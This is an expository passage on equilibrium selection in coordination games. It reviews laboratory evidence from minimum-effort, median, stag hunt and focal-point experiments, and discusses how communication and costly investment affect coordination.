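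The factor of two can be seen in a simplified version where adoption costs every institution 1 and is worth q times the share of others that have adopted. Universal adoption is an equilibrium once q reaches 1. But as adoption grows from none to all, the benefit to the next adopter averages q/2, so the potential per institution changes by q/2 − 1. Universal adoption therefore has a higher potential than no adoption only if q is above 2. In Dong and Wu's model, costs differ between institutions, and the second threshold is higher than the first but less than twice as high.

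If q is 1.5, an institution wants to adopt when more than two-thirds of the others have, the same threshold as in the stag hunt. An established benchmark can then survive for a very long time in a large market, even though the long-run distribution favours no adoption. For a government that already has such a benchmark, the lower threshold probably matters more in practice.

A government could use a temporary subsidy. Suppose 40 per cent of institutions have adopted the bond. Adopting is then worth 0.6, less than it costs, so the share of adopters would shrink. If the government adds 1.1 times the share of adopters to each adopter's benefit, adopting is worth 1.04, more than it costs, and the share grows. Once more than two-thirds have adopted, the government can withdraw the subsidy and the share will keep rising.

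## Which equilibrium do people play in experiments?

In laboratory experiments, people often settle on an equilibrium that is worse for all of them than another they could have reached. Risk dominance predicts their choices better than payoff dominance does, but group size, early outcomes and even the names of the actions can matter more than either. Experimenters usually pay subjects according to a payoff table and don't let them talk. In repeated games, they usually report the result after each round.

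### The minimum-effort game

In one of the best-known experiments, van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, had students choose an effort from 1 to 7. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, gives the rule for a student's pay in each round, in dollars:

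0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

Each student's payoff rises with the lowest effort anyone in the group chooses and falls with the student's own effort. The game has seven equilibria, one for each effort level from 1 to 7, in which everyone chooses that level. All seven are strict, so requiring robustness to trembles rules none of them out. Each student earns $1.30 if everyone chooses 7 and $0.70 if everyone chooses 1, but a student who chooses 7 while somebody else chooses 1 earns only $0.10.

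The students played in groups of 14 to 16. Their first choices varied widely, but most students soon chose the lowest effort. Some groups then played a version in which effort cost nothing, then the original game again, and finally the original game in pairs (one "pair" had three members).

| Players | Cost per unit of effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 14–16 students | $0.10 | 72% reached effort 1 within ten rounds |
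| The same groups | none | 84% chose effort 7 at once, and 96% reached it by round 5 |
| The same groups | $0.10 | 84% reached effort 1 within five rounds |
| Pairs, new partner each round | $0.10 | no clear trend |
| Pairs, same partner throughout | $0.10 | 90% reached effort 7 within seven rounds |

When effort was free, choosing 7 could never lower a student's payoff, and nearly all of them chose it. They evidently understood the payoffs, so the collapse in the other version probably happened because they doubted what the rest of the group would do.

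Those doubts matter more in a large group. One more unit of effort costs 10 cents and brings in 20 cents if everyone else has chosen at least that much, so it is worthwhile only if the chance that they have is at least 50 per cent. In a pair, the other player need only be 50 per cent likely to choose the higher effort, but in a group of fifteen whose members choose independently, each of the other fourteen must be about 95 per cent likely to do so.

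Payoff dominance predicts badly here because it selects effort 7 whatever the size of the group. Maximizing the game's potential predicts better. The potential is 0.20 times the lowest effort minus 0.10 times the sum of all efforts, which equals 0.10 × (2 − n)e when all n players choose effort e. It is highest at effort 1 when there are more than two players. With two players, it is the same at all seven equilibria, which is consistent with the lack of a trend among pairs whose members changed.

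The potential describes a single round, so it cannot explain why fixed pairs did so much better than pairs that changed. Crawford thinks students with a fixed partner also tried to influence that partner's later choices. These students reached effort 7 even though they had just seen large groups collapse twice.

Group size also affects people who play only once and so cannot learn from earlier rounds. In Glätzle-Rützler, Sutter and Zoller (2024), *Coordination Games Played by Children and Teenagers*, 718 Austrian pupils aged 9 to 18 chose between a safe action worth 8 points and an efficient one. The efficient action was worth 9 or 13 points if everyone in the group chose it, and 1 or 5 otherwise. Depending on the version, a pupil had to be at least 58 to 88 per cent sure that everyone else would choose the efficient action for it to be worthwhile. Pupils chose it only 21 per cent of the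 time, and more often in pairs than in groups of five. Better payoffs encouraged efficient choices in pairs but had no significant effect in groups of five. Age had no robust effect on choices.

### The hold of early outcomes

In a 1991 study, van Huyck and colleagues made pay depend on the group's median effort, M, instead of its minimum. A student who chose effort e earned

0.60 + 0.10M − 0.05(M − e)².

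Again there is a strict equilibrium at each effort level, with the same payoffs as before, from $0.70 at effort 1 to $1.30 at effort 7. Most groups had nine students. With three minor exceptions, every group converged within five or ten rounds to the equilibrium at its own first-round median, rather than falling to 1 or rising to 7.

One cautious person can lower a group's minimum but not its median. If all nine members choose 4, four of them could drop to 1 and the median would still be 4. A member who chooses 7 to lead the group upwards also leaves the median at 4, and earns $0.55 instead of $1.00. The first median therefore becomes a precedent that nobody can profitably challenge alone. It is the best predictor of the final equilibrium in this game, but the payoff table does not show what it will be.

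Precedent is weaker in the minimum-effort game. Large groups that had just played a version where effort was free, and almost everyone chose 7, still fell to effort 1 when effort became costly again. Even with 96 per cent of students choosing 7, a group of fifteen would include someone below 7 nearly half the time if their choices were independent. A history of almost universal high effort therefore gives little assurance to a player whose pay depends on the minimum.

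Crawford attributes both results to how people adjust to experience. Suppose everyone in a large minimum-effort group chooses 7 and one person drops to 6. That person now earns $1.20, less than before but more than the $1.10 that everyone else earns, and the others' best reply is to follow. In the median game, someone who drops alone earns less than the rest and has a reason to return. Both equilibria are strict, but only in the median game do these incentives lead back to the original equilibrium after a single deviation.

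### Stag or hare in the laboratory

In 1990, Russell Cooper and colleagues reported failures to reach the payoff-dominant equilibrium in games with three actions. Their 1992 study was the first experiment on the two-action stag hunt, according to *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020). Thirty subjects played 22 rounds of a game in which hunting stag was worthwhile only for someone at least 80 per cent sure that the other player would do the same. When they could not communicate, subjects overwhelmingly chose hare.

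Later results were less uniform. Dal Bó and colleagues combined data from eight experiments with 970 subjects and 18 treatments. In the two treatments where stag was risk-dominant, most subjects chose it in the eighth round. Where it was not, the share choosing stag in that round ranged from 0 to 100 per cent across sessions. So people sometimes coordinate on stag even when hare is risk-dominant.

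Most of these games had similar thresholds, so Dal Bó and colleagues ran a new experiment with a wider range of them. In each of 15 rounds, 70 subjects played sixteen stag hunts on one screen against a partner they had not met before. Two players who both hunted stag always earned 90 points each, and two who both hunted hare earned 60. The table shows the percentage who chose stag in the last round, in bold where stag is risk-dominant.

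| Payoff from hare when the other hunts stag | Lone stag hunter gets 40 | Gets 30 | Gets 20 | Gets 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 50 | 21 | 11 | 9 |
| 65 | **84** | 36 | 20 | 10 |
| 45 | **96** | **80** | **40** | 19 |
| 25 | **97** | **96** | **91** | **57** |

By this round, a majority chose the risk-dominant action in 14 of the 16 games. Payoff dominance, which always predicts stag, matched the majority choice in seven. In the first round, payoff dominance had matched it in eleven games and risk dominance in thirteen. In the game with payoffs of 65 and 10, which has the same threshold of 2/3 as the standard stag hunt, 44 per cent of players chose stag at the start and 10 per cent at the end.

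Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that neither criterion is adequate, because the share of people choosing stag varied greatly even among games where stag was risk-dominant. A better guide is the size of stag's basin of attraction, which here means the highest probability that the other player hunts hare at which stag is still a best reply. Stag is risk-dominant whenever this number is above one half, but people also respond to how far above one half it is. When the number was below one half, its size made little difference in this experiment.

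Sessions of the same game could also end with very different results. In the game with payoffs of 25 and 10, where stag is only just risk-dominant, the share of stag choices rose above 90 per cent in one session and fell below 20 per cent in another.

This experiment's design may partly explain the success of risk dominance. When other subjects played only the game with payoffs of 65 and 20, many more of them chose stag, and the share rose with experience. When that game was one of sixteen, the share choosing stag had fallen to 20 per cent. A single game with five actions produced much the same behaviour as a single game with two, which counts against Dal Bó and colleagues' suspicion that sixteen games at once were too complicated. People's choices in one game may instead depend on the other games they are playing at the time.

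Dislike of risk does not seem to explain the results. The payoffs in game theory already include attitudes to risk, but the money in an experiment may not. Dal Bó and colleagues therefore ran sessions in which points were percentage chances of winning $35. A player who wants the best chance of the prize should then maximise expected points. By the last round, behaviour in these sessions did not differ significantly from behaviour in the other sessions in any of the sixteen games.

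### What the size of the payoffs adds

Risk dominance in a symmetric stag hunt depends only on how sure a hunter must be that the other will hunt stag for it to be worth joining in. In 2001, Raymond Battalio, Larry Samuelson and John van Huyck tested whether anything else affects play, using three games in which a hunter must be 80 per cent sure. For each game, 64 subjects played 75 rounds in eight sessions. The table scales the payoffs so that hunting stag together pays 45 and hunting it alone pays nothing.

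| Both hunt hare | Hare against stag | Optimisation premium | Gain if both hunt stag instead of hare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 42 | 15 | 33 |
| 20 | 40 | 25 | 25 |
| 40 | 35 | 50 | 5 |

The optimisation premium is the sum of what a player loses by deviating alone from each of the two equilibria. If the other player hunts stag with probability p, the advantage of stag over hare is the premium multiplied by (p − 0.8), so a higher premium increases the loss from the wrong choice. Battalio and colleagues found that a higher premium pushed play towards hare, as one would expect if players make large mistakes less often than small ones.

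The riskiness ratio, which is the range of payoffs from hare divided by the range from stag, also changed across the three games above, falling from 0.67 to 0.44 to 0.11. Dubois and colleagues (2012) pointed to this ratio in *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games*. When they raised only the premium, behaviour did not change, but when they lowered only the ratio, subjects chose hare much more often.

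People can play two games differently even when these measures are the same. Silva (2024), in *Coordination in stag hunt games*, compares two games from a 2022 study by Kendall that have the same threshold (54 per cent), premium and riskiness ratio. In the first game, the share of subjects choosing stag fell from 64 per cent in round 1 to 50 per cent by round 75. In the second, it rose from 81 to 88 per cent. Silva attributes the difference in play to how much higher the payoff is in the stag equilibrium than in the hare equilibrium. The measures he reports imply that this payoff gap is 1 point in the first game and 71 in the second.

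The two games are related in the same way as the stag hunts in the earlier example, where each hunter loses 3 whenever the other hunts stag. The games have identical best replies, but people still respond to the difference between the equilibrium payoffs. That response may also explain Dubois and colleagues' result, because lowering the riskiness ratio in their games also reduced the gain from hunting stag together by about three-quarters.

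Silva proposes a score that combines payoff and risk. Rescale a game so that stag pays 1 if both hunt it and 0 if only one does, and suppose that hare then pays α if both hunt it and β against stag. The score is

[e/(e + e^α)] ÷ [e^α/(e^α + e^(1−β))],

and a value above 1 favours stag. The first fraction compares the payoffs in the two equilibria, and the second compares the losses from deviating alone. In the three games of Battalio and colleagues, the score falls from 1.23 to 1.09 to 0.80. Silva finds that it predicts choices better than the earlier measures across ten experiments with 33 games.

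However, subjects seem to settle on stag only when the score is well above 1. Dal Bó and colleagues' game with payoffs of 65 and 10 has a score of 1.03, yet only 10 per cent of subjects chose stag in its last round. The formula usefully summarises behaviour, but it doesn't give either hunter a reason to expect the other to choose stag.

*To Catch a Stag* (Jagau 2024) comes closer to explaining why payoffs matter in this way. The experiment varied strategic incentives separately from the effects of a player's choice on the other's payoff. Subjects received no feedback and reported what they expected others to do. Payoff dominance and risk dominance each had a significant effect of their own. Differences in subjects' beliefs accounted for their responses to risk dominance and for most of their responses to payoff dominance. So people who chose the efficient action mostly did so because they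 expected others to choose it, rather than out of generosity or team reasoning.

The most awkward result for Harsanyi and Selten comes from Keser and Vogt (2000), *Why do experimental subjects choose an equilibrium*. Their game had two actions per player and two strict equilibria, one of which was both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. Only about half of the subjects chose the action that belongs to that equilibrium. Changing the order of Harsanyi and Selten's two criteria cannot explain this, since both select the same equilibrium. Keser and Vogt propose a modified version of risk dominance to explain the other subjects' choices.

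### Labels

In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people can coordinate by using features of a situation that are not in the payoff table. If two people win a prize for naming the same side of a coin, they have no reason based on the payoffs to prefer heads to tails. But if heads comes to mind first, and each expects the other to notice this, both can choose heads. Schelling called such an outcome a focal point. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* quotes his remark that "any key that is mutually recognised as the key becomes the key".

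Under a theory that makes no use of the names of actions, such as Harsanyi and Selten's, the two players would randomise and match only half the time, or one time in ten if there were ten equally good options. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, compared people who could give any answer they liked with people who tried to match a partner. The second group's answers were much more concentrated on a few options. According to *Focal points in experimental bargaining games*, many later experiments have confirmed that people easily find focal points when all the equilibria have the same payoffs.

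Labels are therefore the best available predictor of play in games of pure coordination, where neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance distinguishes between the equilibria. Players face the same problem when choosing between (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in the quadratic game with a = b = 2.

Labels are less reliable when the players want different outcomes. In one of Schelling's informal experiments, matching on heads paid one player $3 and the other $2, and matching on tails reversed these amounts. Of the 22 players who gained more from heads, 16 chose it, and so did 15 of the 22 who gained more from tails, accepting the smaller amount in order to match. Random pairs with one player from each group would have matched 58 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent in the mixed equilibrium.

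More systematic experiments have been less encouraging. Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich reported in 2008 that, in some games with two actions, a payoff difference of about 2 per cent between the players was enough to bring coordination below the rate that random choice would produce. The mixed equilibrium does not explain this, because it predicts a matching rate of almost exactly one half when the difference is so small. Unequal payoffs probably lead players to consider whose favourite to choose, so they may pay less attention to the label and draw opposite conclusions.

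When players prefer different equilibria, a cue that distinguishes the players can help them coordinate better than one that distinguishes the actions. In the battle of the sexes, for example, an experimenter can describe one player as moving first even though the other will not see that move. The order of moves then changes neither the payoffs nor what either player knows about the other's choice, but it can suggest whose preferred equilibrium both should play.

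### Does a promise to hunt stag help?

Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that even if hunters talk beforehand and agree to hunt stag, their agreement conveys no information. In the standard stag hunt, a hunter who plans to take a hare still gains if the other hunter believes his promise to hunt stag (3 instead of 2), so the promise should not change the listener's estimate of what the speaker will do.

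Aumann's argument applies only when a hare hunter does strictly better if the other hunter hunts stag. If a hare were worth 2 whatever the other hunter did, someone who planned to take a hare would gain nothing from a false promise to hunt stag. If it were worth less when the other hunted stag, that person would rather tell the truth.

Cooper and colleagues' 1992 stag hunt does not meet this condition, because hare paid the same whatever the other player chose. Players consistently reached the stag equilibrium when both could send a message, but not when only one could. This makes sense if each player needs reassurance, since the sender of a one-way message learns nothing about the other player and may still worry that the other is unconvinced. The same researchers had earlier found one-way messages more effective in the battle of the sexes, where players need only decide whose favourite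 to choose and two messages can contradict each other.

Kenneth Clark, Stephen Kay and Martin Sefton tested Aumann's argument more directly in 2001 by comparing stag hunts with different payoffs from taking a hare alone. Messages moved play towards stag, but less so when a hare hunter strictly gained from being believed. This result supports Aumann's argument as a claim about which promises people trust, though other researchers have called the evidence inconclusive.

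Gary Charness found in 2000 that one-way promises worked well when the speaker sent the message before choosing an action, but less well when the speaker chose first. The payoffs, and therefore the incentive to mislead, were the same in both cases. People who have not yet decided may treat their own promise as a decision, and listeners seem to expect this. In Aumann's argument, by contrast, the speaker has already decided what to do before sending the message.

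So promises help more often than Aumann's argument suggests, but how much they help depends on payoffs that don't affect which outcomes are equilibria.

### Signals that cost something

A costly action can be more informative than a promise. In *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams*, Gill, Prowse and Reddinger (2025) had 606 students play a three-round game in which they could first invest in a team and then choose between a risky team task and a safe individual one. The individual task always paid 73 points. The team task initially paid 87 if both players chose it and 17 to anyone who chose it alone, so it had the higher expected payoff only if the other player was more than 80 per cent likely to choose it too.

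Each investment cost 15 points and raised the payoff from joint team work by between 2 and 20 points for the rest of the match. If both players invested in the first round of a match with the highest return, the payoff rose to 127 and the required certainty fell to 51 per cent. A player who means to choose the individual task in the last round has no reason to pay 15 points to raise the team payoff, so a partner who sees the investment can infer that the player plans to choose the team task. This is the reasoning behind forward induction, and Gill and colleagues find evidence that investment can work as a signal in this way.

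Most pairs coordinated on the team task, even though risk dominance favoured the individual task at the start. Fewer pairs invested the amount that was best for both, and only 43 per cent of matches were fully efficient. Investment rose strongly when the return on it was higher.

The results also depended on who was playing. Before the main game, the students played seven ordinary stag hunts without feedback, and those more inclined to choose stag later invested more and chose the team task more often. A one-standard-deviation increase in a pair's average inclination to choose stag raised its chance of full efficiency by about seven percentage points. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2025) likewise find in *Coordination and Cooperation* that people who choose stag in a simple stag hunt are more likely to cooperate in indefinitely repeated games. Some people are apparently more willing than others to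 rely on a partner, so two pairs with the same payoffs and information can reach different equilibria.
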